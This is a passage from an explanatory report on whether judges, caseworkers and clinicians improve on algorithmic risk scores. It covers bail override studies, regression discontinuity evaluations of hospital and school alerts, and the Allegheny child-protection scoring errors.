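Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₐ(*Rⱼ*)

where *Rⱼ* is the share of defendants the judge releases and *Mⱼ* is the share of those released who go on to pretrial misconduct. *M*ₐ(*Rⱼ*) is the misconduct rate that would follow if the algorithm released the same share of defendants, lowest scores first. A positive number means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

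This differs slightly from the effect of human discretion defined at the start, because the benchmark is not the recommendation the judge saw. The comparison holds the number of people jailed fixed and varies only who is jailed.

*M*ₐ is hard to estimate because the algorithm would release some defendants whom the judge jailed. For example, with a cut-off of 17 on the detailed version of the new-crime score, which runs from 0 to 30, the algorithm would release about 80% of defendants. We want to know how many of them would misbehave if all of them went free, but most judges jail a few.

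Suppose three judges released 80%, 90% and 95% of the low scorers they saw, and 11%, 12% and 12.5% of those released then committed misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each extra percentage point released, so a straight line through the three judges' rates reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%. Because the rota gave each judge a comparable set of low scorers, 13% is an estimate for the whole group, including the people some judges jailed.

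Those three judges are invented, but 13.0% is the study's actual estimate for this cut-off. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants and 16% of those she releases misbehave, her Δ is 16 − 13 = 3 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, she and the algorithm would each release 800 people, and 128 of hers would misbehave compared with 104 of the algorithm's. A colleague with the same release rate and a misconduct rate of 12% would have a Δ of −1 percentage point.

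Angelova and colleagues repeat the extrapolation at nine cut-offs, at which the algorithm would release between 69% and 100% of defendants. They then join the results with straight lines to get a benchmark for every judge. They also adjust for time and shift, since judges who work nights see different cases from those who work days.

Angelova and colleagues credit the idea of fixing the release rate to earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). They describe the 2018 paper as influential evidence that algorithms can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. Angelova and colleagues examine whether judges who already have the algorithm's advice do better than the algorithm.

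### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found that, on average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates (standard error 0.5), a substantial difference given the overall misconduct rate of 15.9%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

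Those shares are corrected for chance variation in judges' misconduct rates. In the raw data, 76% of judges had a misconduct rate above their benchmark, but some judges had little more than 100 cases, so luck strongly affected their rates. If 100 judges were all truly 2 points worse than the algorithm, and their estimates were typically off by 3 points in either direction, about 25 of them would wrongly appear to beat it. Angelova and colleagues estimate how much of the spread between judges is noise of this kind, use that to calculate the probability that each judge is truly worse than the algorithm, and average the probabilities. This raises the share from 76% to 90%. A second correction method gives 92%.

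The 10% is therefore an estimate about judges as a group, and the study can't reliably identify the six or so judges who beat the algorithm. The estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as 22%. The correction also assumes that the judges' true results follow a bell curve, which always implies that a few judges beat the algorithm, whether or not any really do. The evidence that most judges do worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that some do better.

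Judges differ from one another in a lasting way that luck alone would not produce. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points above the algorithm's.

### What the overrides do to 1,000 cases

Judges overrode the algorithm in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and 12% of those where it recommended release. Suppose that the algorithm recommends detention for 160 of 1,000 defendants and release for the other 840, which is close to the actual proportions. The judges then release about 86 of the 160 and jail about 101 of the 840. Altogether, about 187 people get a different decision from the one recommended, yet the number in jail rises only from 160 to about 174. (The exact counts in the study give 183 changed decisions and a rise from 155 to 172.)

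The judges' discretion therefore changes the result for nearly one defendant in five, mostly by changing who is detained rather than how many people are. Of the high-scoring people whom judges released against the recommendation, 29% later committed misconduct, compared with 14% of the low-scoring people whom they released as recommended. The scores therefore had some predictive value among the people judges chose to release. The comparison alone doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because the high scorers who stayed in jail might have been even riskier.

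Some of these overrides reflect the defendant's ability to pay bail, not the judge's intention. The study counts a person as released if he gets out at any point before the case ends, and 82% of the high scorers who got out did so on money bail. It therefore records a lenient override when a judge sets bail at an amount she expects to keep a high scorer in jail but his family finds the money, and a harsh override when she expects a low scorer to pay but he can't.

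Pretrial services officers also used discretion. They can recommend departing from the algorithm with a supervisor's approval, and nearly all such recommendations are for detention. Officers had recommended an override in 31% of the cases where judges made harsh overrides, compared with 6% of those where judges followed the algorithm's recommendation to release.

### What the better judges do differently

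To compare better and worse judges, Angelova and colleagues put 19 judges in a "high-skill" group and the other 43 in a "low-skill" group. They count a judge as high-skill unless the estimated probability that she does worse than the algorithm is at least 90%, so the high-skill group includes some judges who probably do worse.

The two groups override the algorithm about equally often and release people at nearly identical rates at every score level. They give similar weight to the factors the algorithm uses. Years of experience, gender, race, party and having a law degree don't reliably predict which group a judge belongs to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 12), but with 62 judges and this many traits to test, one such result could easily be chance.

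The groups seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, then compared the judges with their own imitations. Misconduct was 1.7 points lower under the better judges than under their imitation, and 2.8 points higher under the worse judges than under theirs. The better judges gained more from relevant facts that only they could see than they lost to noise, while the worse judges lost more to noise than they gained from such facts.

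Some of the noise is visible in the records. An out-of-state address is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct, but under the worse judges, defendants with one were 9 percentage points less likely to be free than otherwise similar defendants. Under the better judges, the gap was 3 points. The worse judges also gave less weight than the better ones to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

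Judges' reactions to unrelated cases support the same conclusion. Occasionally a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge released him, and his arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant. Over the four shifts after such a case, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed, though the difference between the groups just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

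Angelova and colleagues also surveyed judges about how they set money bail, and 28 answered the relevant questions. The better judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

At a given score, the better judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. This complicates the comparison, because if treatment or supervision reduces misconduct, the better judges may be preventing it as well as predicting it. The method can't separate the two effects, because it assumes that a defendant's behaviour after release doesn't depend on the conditions the judge sets. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that money bail doesn't deter misconduct, but that research doesn't establish whether treatment or supervision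 does.

They conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every judge, since strict rules would prevent many bad overrides but also the good ones. This agrees with earlier work they cite, including a 2022 paper by Rambachan, on the harm that strict guidelines can do when people differ in ability. But a court would struggle to give discretion only to its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them.

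### How much depends on the extrapolation

Without random assignment, the data could only place the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm between 0% (assuming every jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released) and 98% (assuming none would have). Random assignment narrows that range, but this relies on the rota giving judges comparable caseloads. Defendants' recorded characteristics don't significantly predict whether they get a lenient judge (*p* = 0.28), though the result is closer to statistical significance among people with a detention recommendation (*p* = 0.06).

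The extrapolation must also be right about people whom most judges jail. Angelova and colleagues try several alternatives. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve raises the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm to 98%. Extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge, then assuming the worst about everyone that judge jailed, still gives a share of 87%. The results hold up because the extrapolation is short. Judges already release 88% of the people for whom the algorithm recommends release, and at the lower scores at least one judge generally releases everybody.

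Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges would reduce misconduct if they chose at random whom to release. This more dramatic claim is much less secure, because it depends on what the misconduct rate would be if everyone were released, including the high scorers, of whom judges release only about half. The study extrapolates a rate of 14.7%, which is lower than the 15.9% among the people whom judges actually released.

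Both figures can be right only if the jailed defendants were less likely to misbehave if released than the defendants whom judges did release. In a rough calculation, 147 of every 1,000 defendants would misbehave if all went free. Judges released 828, of whom 132 misbehaved. That leaves 15 among the 172 in jail, or 9%, compared with 16% of those released. Judges may have chosen that badly, but the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, and at 20% the judges would have done better than chance.

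The share of judges who do worse than random also depends heavily on the method. It is 92% with the flexible curve, 41% without the adjustment for shifts, and 20% when only missed court dates count as misconduct. Most judges probably do worse than the algorithm, but it is unknown whether they do worse than random.

The same figures support the study's observation that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it has now. The number of people who misbehave would still rise, from 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because many more people would be free. A city might accept that increase in order to empty its pretrial jail, which Angelova and colleagues estimate would free about 1,950 more people a year.

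### Whether the judges were trying to do something else

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk accurately but cared more about something else, such as the defendant's children. The comparison counts this as an error. Angelova and colleagues defend that choice because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date.

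They also test whether judges look worse than the algorithm because they worry mainly about serious crime, while the measure counts every missed hearing. The results suggest otherwise, since the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is 94% for new violent crime and 76% for missed court dates alone. It is 91% when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society. Nor do judges seem to be accepting more misconduct for the sake of racial equality, since two thirds of them produced larger gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

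These tests rule out some simple explanations, but each covers only one alternative aim. Judges may weigh a job, a sick parent or their own reputation differently from case to case, and no record of misconduct would reveal it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) documented at least one outside influence in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, where they found that judges followed more detention recommendations just before standing for re-election. If judges have other aims, the study still shows that their decisions fall short of the legal goal, but not that poor prediction is the reason.

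### Why the Wisconsin trial seems to disagree

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone made more mistakes than the judge, at least for new violent crime. This finding appears to conflict with that of Angelova and colleagues because the two studies compare judges with different versions of an algorithm's rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were much harsher than the judge's decisions (cash bail in about 36% of cases, against 25%). Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by moving the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as the judge.

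The table below uses their published estimates to show how much this matters. It counts mistakes per 1,000 defendants in the mid-Atlantic city, giving equal weight to releasing someone who misbehaves and jailing someone who would have behaved. The last row applies a stricter cut-off than the city's own.

| | Released | Released and misbehaved | Jailed but would have behaved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
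| Judges | 828 | 132 | 157 | 289 |
| Algorithm at the judges' release rate | 828 | 112 | 137 | 249 |
| Algorithm with a stricter cut-off | 694 | 80 | 239 | 319 |

The algorithm makes 40 fewer mistakes than the judges when it releases as many people as they do, and 30 more when it uses the stricter cut-off. The scores, judges and defendants are the same in both comparisons. A court deciding whether to make its current recommendations binding needs the second comparison, which is the Wisconsin kind. The first tests whether a court's scores rank people better than its judges do.

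The choice of benchmark could therefore explain the disagreement, but testing this would require repeating the Wisconsin analysis with a cut-off that recommends cash bail for 25% of people.

The tools and courts differ too. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and has updated it several times, while Dane County used the PSA, which other places also use. The Dane County judge sometimes heard from lawyers and had more information than judges who decide from a report before the hearing. The studies also define their outcomes differently. The Dane County study counts a defendant who pays cash bail and goes home as restricted, while the mid-Atlantic study counts that defendant as released.

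The Wisconsin trial had only one judge. If about 10% of judges beat the algorithm even at their own release rate, finding one who does is not very surprising. The trial has the stronger design because researchers controlled who saw the PSA and didn't need to extrapolate, but the mid-Atlantic study provides far more evidence about how judges vary.

### Overrides in hiring and parole

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, reached a similar conclusion about managers. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at 131 locations on different dates. The test produced a recommendation about each applicant, which managers could ignore. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the recommendations more often ended up with worse workers on average. If they had mostly overruled the test because they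 knew something useful about the applicants, they should have ended up with better workers.

Hoffman and colleagues compare managers who were not randomly assigned applicants. Managers who often overrule the test may work in places where good applicants are harder to keep, or may want qualities that the researchers' measure of a good hire leaves out. The researchers try to address the first problem by comparing similar pools of applicants, but they can't rule out every difference between the pools. Their result also doesn't clearly extend to bail, where the judges who overrode most often were not reliably worse than the rest.

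*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) appears to show parole officers doing better than an algorithm. It uses records of people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A risk score from 1 to 10 recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, and officers can choose a different level. Among 8,352 people with scores near a cut-off, officers raised the level for 1,254 and lowered it for 941. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of those whose level was raised, 63% of those whose level was lowered, and 62% of those for whom officers followed the recommendation. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that raising the level reduces reoffending and that lowering it makes no significant difference, so officers can lower it to save effort without adding to crime.

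That conclusion depends on parolees having been assigned to officers at random. *Striking a Balance* describes random assignment as a feature of its own research, but the data are administrative records from years earlier, and the same paper warns that parole agencies often don't assign cases randomly. If Georgia didn't, the groups may have differed to begin with. Parolees with harsh overrides were a little older at release than those whose officers followed the recommendation, and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which might account for some of their lower rearrest rate.

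Even with perfect random assignment, a lower rearrest rate could mean that officers choose well or only that Georgia's standard supervision is too light. A harsh override gives a parolee more supervision, which may reduce reoffending whoever receives it. To credit the officers' judgement, we would have to know that the extra supervision did more good for the people they picked than it would have done for the same number of people picked by score. This comparison is the parole equivalent of fixing the release rate.

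## Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off

Wisconsin's schools used an early-warning system that labelled students as being at low, moderate or high risk of not finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 70% of students labelled high risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk. The high-risk students were already more likely to drop out, so this gap doesn't mean that the label harmed them.

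The label depended on a detailed score, however, and changed at a cut-off, so two students with almost identical scores could get different labels. If graduation rates also change abruptly at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

### Measuring the gap at the cut-off

Let *S* be the score, *c* the cut-off and *Y* the outcome, such as whether a patient deteriorates. Suppose that cases at or above *c* trigger an alert. The estimate is the difference between two limits:

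τ = lim(*s* → *c* from above) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim(*s* → *c* from below) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]

The first term is the average outcome that cases with an alert approach as their scores fall towards the cut-off. The second is the average that cases without an alert approach as their scores rise towards it. The difference between them is the effect of the alert if, without any alert, the average outcome would have changed smoothly with the score.

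Comparing only the average outcomes on each side of the cut-off gives the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital sends an alert at a score of 65. Without alerts, a patient's risk of deteriorating rises by 1 percentage point per point of score and reaches 30% at 65. The alert cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. The average risk is then 27.5% for patients scoring between 60 and 65, and 22.5% for those scoring between 65 and 70. The difference is only 5 percentage points, half the true effect, because the patients with alerts were sicker to begin with.

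Researchers therefore fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the lines where they meet the cut-off. With *T* = 1 for cases that trigger the alert and *T* = 0 for the rest, they fit

*Y* = α + τ*T* + β(*S* − *c*) + γ*T*(*S* − *c*) + error

using only cases whose scores lie within a distance *h* of the cut-off. Here β is the slope of the line below the cut-off, and γ lets the slope differ above it. In the example, both lines rise by 1 point per point of score, one reaches 30% at 65 and the other starts there at 20%, so τ is −10.

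The distance *h* is the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth leaves few cases, so chance strongly affects the result. A wide one includes cases far from the cut-off, where the true relationship may not be a straight line. More flexible curves can make the problem worse by swinging up or down at the edge of the data and creating a false jump. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *how to think about the large estimated effects* (2022), mentions such edge effects as a feature of problematic studies.

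The design also fails if people can control which side of the cut-off a case falls on. Some of the Polish job-centre clerks described earlier adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. In a system like that, jobseekers just past a cut-off might be the ones a clerk was keen to help, and would differ from those just short of it. Researchers check for this by counting cases at each score, since manipulation tends to leave too many cases on one side of the cut-off and too few on the other. They also run the same regression on facts that the label can't have changed, such as age. A jump in average age at the cut-off would suggest that the groups were never comparable. Passing both checks is reassuring, but neither can detect a difference in something nobody recorded.

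### An alert for hospital patients at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) shows the clearest benefit in this group of studies. It evaluated alerts at Stanford Hospital based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient is about to get seriously worse. According to a summary of the study by Hakimzada, a hospital physician at Mount Sinai in New York, software recalculated the index every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures, on a scale from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were supposed to meet briefly and work through a checklist.

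Four general medicine units admitted 9,938 patients between January 2021 and November 2022. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose scores were close to the threshold, and their median age was 76. An escalation of care meant that staff called a rapid response team (a group that comes to the bedside in an emergency), staff moved the patient to intensive care, or the patient's heart or breathing stopped. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients with an escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no jump there in the patient characteristics they measured.

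That interval is very wide. At the central estimate, the hospital would prevent an escalation for about 1 in 10 borderline patients who triggered an alert, but the interval runs from 1 in 5 to 1 in 125. A hospital deciding whether the alerts justify the interruptions might well choose differently depending on which figure is right.

The central estimate may also be too high. The interval implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, so an estimated benefit would be statistically significant only if it were nearly 10 points or more. If the alert really prevented 4 escalations per 100 patients, any significant estimate would be more than double the true benefit. This doesn't prove that the estimate is too high, but a repeat of the study would be more likely to find a smaller effect than a larger one.

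Staff also partly control the outcome, because they decide whether to call a rapid response team. A nurse who has just agreed a plan with the physician may no longer need to make the call, so some of the fall could reflect a different way of managing the same illness. Hakimzada notes that mortality did not fall, but deaths are less common than escalations, and 963 patients may be too few to show a modest change.

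The study also cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of what staff did with it. Ron Li, its senior author, says in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024) that the alert triggers "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened". That conversation might help any patient of this kind, even one not picked out by an algorithm. To find out, a hospital would have to arrange the same conversations for patients chosen in some other way. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a review of research related to nursing, makes the general point that such studies evaluate a model together with its workflow.

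When the hospital tested the score on earlier patients, only about 20% of those it flagged had a deterioration event in the next 6 to 18 hours. Li thinks a prediction can justify a conversation without being right most of the time. He also reports that staff worried about alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention after too many false alarms.

The estimate applies to patients with scores near 65, whose decline, as Li says, may not be obvious to the people treating them. Nurses would probably notice a patient at 90 without an alert, so an alert there might add little. Multiplying 10.4 points by the total number of alerts would therefore be a mistake.

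### A colour beside a student's name in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's system had a similar purpose but was much less closely tied to action. According to Liu and colleagues, the state's Department of Public Instruction ran it from 2012 to 2023. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes a list that schools received twice a year, with a colour beside each student's name: red for high risk, yellow for moderate and green for low.

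The colour was based on a predicted probability of graduating on time, which the software calculated from more than 40 facts about the student and the school. The software put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of this probability. It labelled the student red if the whole range lay below 0.785, green if the whole range lay above it, and yellow if the range straddled it. The cut-off between red and yellow was therefore a predicted probability of about 0.755, and the cut-off between yellow and green was about 0.815. A lower probability means a higher risk, so students below each cut-off have the more serious label.

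Perdomo and colleagues had records for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts, with scores from 2013–14 onwards and outcomes up to 2021. They limited the main analysis to districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, and to students whose scores were within 0.01 of a cut-off. They found that scores did not bunch at the cut-offs, and that students just above and just below had similar attendance and backgrounds. They estimated that changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, but the interval includes zero. For a change from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

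The table shows how the moderate-to-high estimate varies with the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth | Students | Change in on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

Each doubling of the bandwidth nearly doubles the number of students and narrows the interval by about 30%. Perdomo and colleagues describe the conclusions as largely insensitive to the bandwidth, which is fair in that all three intervals include zero. But the central estimate halves when the bandwidth doubles, so the figure of "about 5 points" is unreliable.

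The data are consistent with the label having no effect, but also with a 5-point effect on graduation rates, so the study doesn't show that the label was useless. Perdomo and colleagues point out that 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th.

The statistical evidence that alerts work better in hospitals than in schools is weak. Zero falls just inside the interval from the Wisconsin school study and just outside the one from the Stanford hospital study. The Wisconsin estimate is also the more precise, with an interval about 14 points wide compared with 19 for Stanford.

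If the difference is real, the workflow is an obvious possible explanation. Stanford's alert reached two named people within minutes, with instructions on what to do next. Wisconsin's department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues report that it gave no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help students received. Without that record, we don't know whether school counsellors treated students with a red label any differently. They may have ignored the colours, or given extra help that made little difference.

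A counsellor could also have used the system in a way that this design can't detect. Schools could see the score as well as the colour, so a counsellor who worked down the list in order of score would have treated students just below and just above a cut-off almost identically. The scores might have helped many students without producing a jump at the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues looked for such wider effects and found that adding the system's past outputs did not improve forecasts of graduation that already used all the facts about a student. This test works only if the outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the student. The only such variation came from the state retraining its model each year, so the test might have missed a real effect.

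Even a clear benefit at the cut-off wouldn't prove that schools needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues built one model from all the available facts and another from facts about schools and districts alone, then compared the 11% of students each ranked most at risk. On-time graduation rates were 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. They argue that directing help by school would do as much good. Their argument depends on the help raising graduation rates by the same number of points in both groups, which nobody has tested.

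At the same score, non-White students were less likely to graduate than White students. As a result, some non-White students missed the red label even though they were at greater risk than White students who got it.

### An overnight change in Travis County

The cut-off can also be a date. On 14 January 2013, Travis County in Texas began scoring nearly everyone its police arrested. Before then, it had used no research-based score outside a small pilot. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compare defendants booked into jail shortly before and after that day. Officials had not publicised the exact date, so it seems very unlikely that anyone timed an arrest around it.

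A pretrial officer calculated the score from an interview and the defendant's record, and often added a recommendation. Before the change, judges had neither the score nor a recommendation, so this study, unlike the other two, comes close to measuring the effect of showing judges the score. Releases without payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, both in relative terms. The 2018 working paper has similar estimates, which correspond to 3 to 5 percentage points more releases without payment and about 3 points less detention.

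Not everyone booked after the change had a score on file. The share with a score jumped by about 80 percentage points, because defence lawyers sometimes persuaded officers not to do the assessment and because some scores probably went unrecorded. When crossing a cut-off changes only the probability of an action, researchers call the design "fuzzy" and can divide one jump by the other:

effect of the action = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the probability of the action

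If releases without payment rose by 4 points, the effect on the defendants whom officers scored because of the policy would be 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. This holds only if the policy changed nothing for defendants without a score. Sloan and colleagues report the policy's effect on all defendants, without this division. That seems wise because judges and pretrial staff received training at about the same time and may have started treating all defendants differently.

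When the cut-off is a date, anything else that changed that week could be mistaken for an effect of the scores. Sloan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates. The estimated rise in releases without payment was as large as the real one for about 2% of these false dates, and the estimated fall in detention was as large for about 4%. The real effects therefore stand out from the court's usual variation, though not by a huge margin. Defendants' characteristics also changed little, and only 2 of 21 estimates were statistically significant.

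Violent rearrests before trial did not increase. Non-violent rearrests may have risen by about 1 percentage point, but that result appears with only some methods. The increase in releases seems to have mainly benefited poor defendants, who are the least likely to be able to pay bail.

Neither the rise in releases nor the fall in detention lasted more than two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have paid attention to the scores just after their training and then lost interest. When the cut-off is a date, the "borderline" cases are those closest to the launch, when a new tool gets the most attention. An analyst who looked only at the jump at the launch would have greatly overestimated the county's gains over the following year.

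Comparisons over longer periods avoid that error and can pick up habits that take months to form, but they can also pick up the effects of other reforms. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, for example, studies how often judges included confinement in their sentences, using more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, introduced a risk tool called COMPAS.

### What the jump leaves out

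A jump in decisions at a cut-off, such as the one in Virginia's sentencing, is good evidence that the label influenced people. Other rules may change at the same score, however, and Albright addresses this problem in Kentucky by combining the cut-off with the date of a new policy. The jump provides very little evidence about whether people were right to depart from the label.

Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 defendants just below a cut-off and detention for 100 just above it, and judges release 70 of the first group and 56 of the second. If a detention recommendation never makes a judge more lenient, each group contains about 30 people whom judges would detain whatever the recommendation, 56 whom they would release either way, and 14 whom they would release only if the algorithm recommended it.

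Suppose police later rearrest 13 people in the first group and 8 in the second. All of the difference comes from the 14 people whose treatment changed, so about 5 of those 14, or 36%, would have been rearrested if released. This is the fuzzy calculation again (5 percentage points divided by 0.14). In these cases, following the recommendation leads to 5 fewer rearrests and 14 more people in jail.

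The overrides are in the other two groups. Below the cut-off, judges jailed 30 people against the recommendation, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Comparing cases across the cut-off can't show this, because judges also jail their counterparts above it. Above the cut-off, judges released 56 people against the recommendation, of whom 8 were rearrested. The court can get that figure from its records, but it still has to decide whether keeping 56 people out of jail justifies 8 rearrests. The jump at the cut-off doesn't measure the effect of human discretion on rearrests, which depends on everyone in these two groups.

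Overrides near a cut-off are also the weakest test of a judge's judgement, because a slightly different score would have reversed the algorithm's recommendation. A judge who frees someone with the highest possible score departs much further from the recommendation, and a study of borderline defendants can't assess whether such overrides are sound.

A court can use these estimates to predict the effect of moving the cut-off slightly, because the people who got a new label would resemble the people in the study. The estimates are less reliable for a large move, because the defendants would be different and judges might trust the label less once it covered many people they considered safe. Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), as summarised by Liu and colleagues, warn that if officials try to build social preferences into a prediction, decision-makers with other preferences may ignore it altogether.

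## What happens when the score is wrong by accident

A cut-off gives different labels to cases that are almost the same. A software fault can even give a family with a long history of neglect the score of a family with none. Because the fault changes the score but not the family's circumstances, the decision helps to show whether the reviewer follows the score or looks at the facts. Researchers can insert errors on purpose when they test how people review a language model's output. But deliberately showing wrong scores to child-protection workers would put children at risk, so for decisions like theirs, researchers have to wait for accidental errors.

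Suppose a score runs from 1 to 20. Workers investigate 70% of the families who correctly score 18. A fault displays 12 for some other families who should also have scored 18, and workers investigate 60% of those. Among families who really do score 12, workers investigate 30%. Let *D* = 1 if a worker orders an investigation, and let *C* be the correct score and *S* the displayed one. Then, in percentage points:

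Effect of the number = E[*D* | *C* = 18, *S* = 12] − E[*D* | *C* = 18, *S* = 18] = 60 − 70 = −10

Effect of the facts = E[*D* | *C* = 18, *S* = 12] − E[*D* | *C* = 12, *S* = 12] = 60 − 30 = +30

These workers rely mostly on the facts, but the wrong score still prevents 10 investigations for every 100 families it affects. A researcher who made only the second comparison would see that workers catch some errors but could easily miss the errors they don't catch. Both comparisons assume that the fault affects otherwise similar families at random.

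### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-known accident of this kind happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or to screen it out. (The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse.) The worker has the caller's account and the county's records on everyone involved, which can include hundreds of items, such as earlier reports and criminal history.

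Since August 2016 workers have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The original version predicted whether each child would be removed from home and whether somebody would report the child again. The worker saw only the highest score for any child on either prediction. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the software flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

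### Families whose records came back as zero

For a time after the launch, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool might count no earlier reports for a parent who had several. The county eventually found and disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers had seen up to December 2017 with scores recalculated afterwards. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

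These workers did respond to the tool, so its errors could affect their decisions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper with the same main title, compare 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after it. Among reports that the correct score would have flagged, the share that workers screened in rose from 65% to 77%. Among the rest, it fell from 61% to 49%.

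Yet workers often departed from the displayed score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, but only 15% of the second. Because both groups had displayed scores in the same range, the difference in screening rates shows that workers were using other information.

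The other comparison, which holds the correct score fixed, gives a stranger result. If workers followed the number, they should have screened in fewer of the families whose displayed score was too low. They screened in more. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for these families as for families with the same correct score on display. (If workers would otherwise screen in 50% of a group, odds 1.7 times as high mean 63%.)

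The fault was probably not random, since it is hard to believe that showing workers a lower score made them more worried. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no record, so the fault would tend to affect families with long histories, and those histories may have worried workers more than they raised the score. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the details of the case. The affected families also turned out to need more help, since investigations of them were more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

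Fogliato and colleagues' conclusion that workers did not follow the tool indiscriminately is well supported. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that workers avoided errors of omission, meaning failures to act because the tool gave no warning. Suppose workers would have screened in 80% of the affected families had they seen the correct score, but the low score cut this to 72%. If they screened in 65% of unaffected families with the same correct score, they would look vigilant by comparison, even though the fault had stopped 8 investigations per 100 affected families.

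Some recalculated scores differ from the displayed scores only because the county's information changed after the call, for example about which adult was the suspected perpetrator. If a worker screened in a report and the resulting investigation uncovered that information, the recalculated score would rise, and she would get credit for spotting an error that did not exist when she made her decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the zeros did.

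### Flags that should not have been there

Other errors flagged reports by mistake, and a worker who disagreed with the flag had to ask a supervisor for permission to screen the report out. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers screened in 66% of all flagged reports, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They take this as a sign that workers could recognise a wrong flag even when rejecting it took extra effort.

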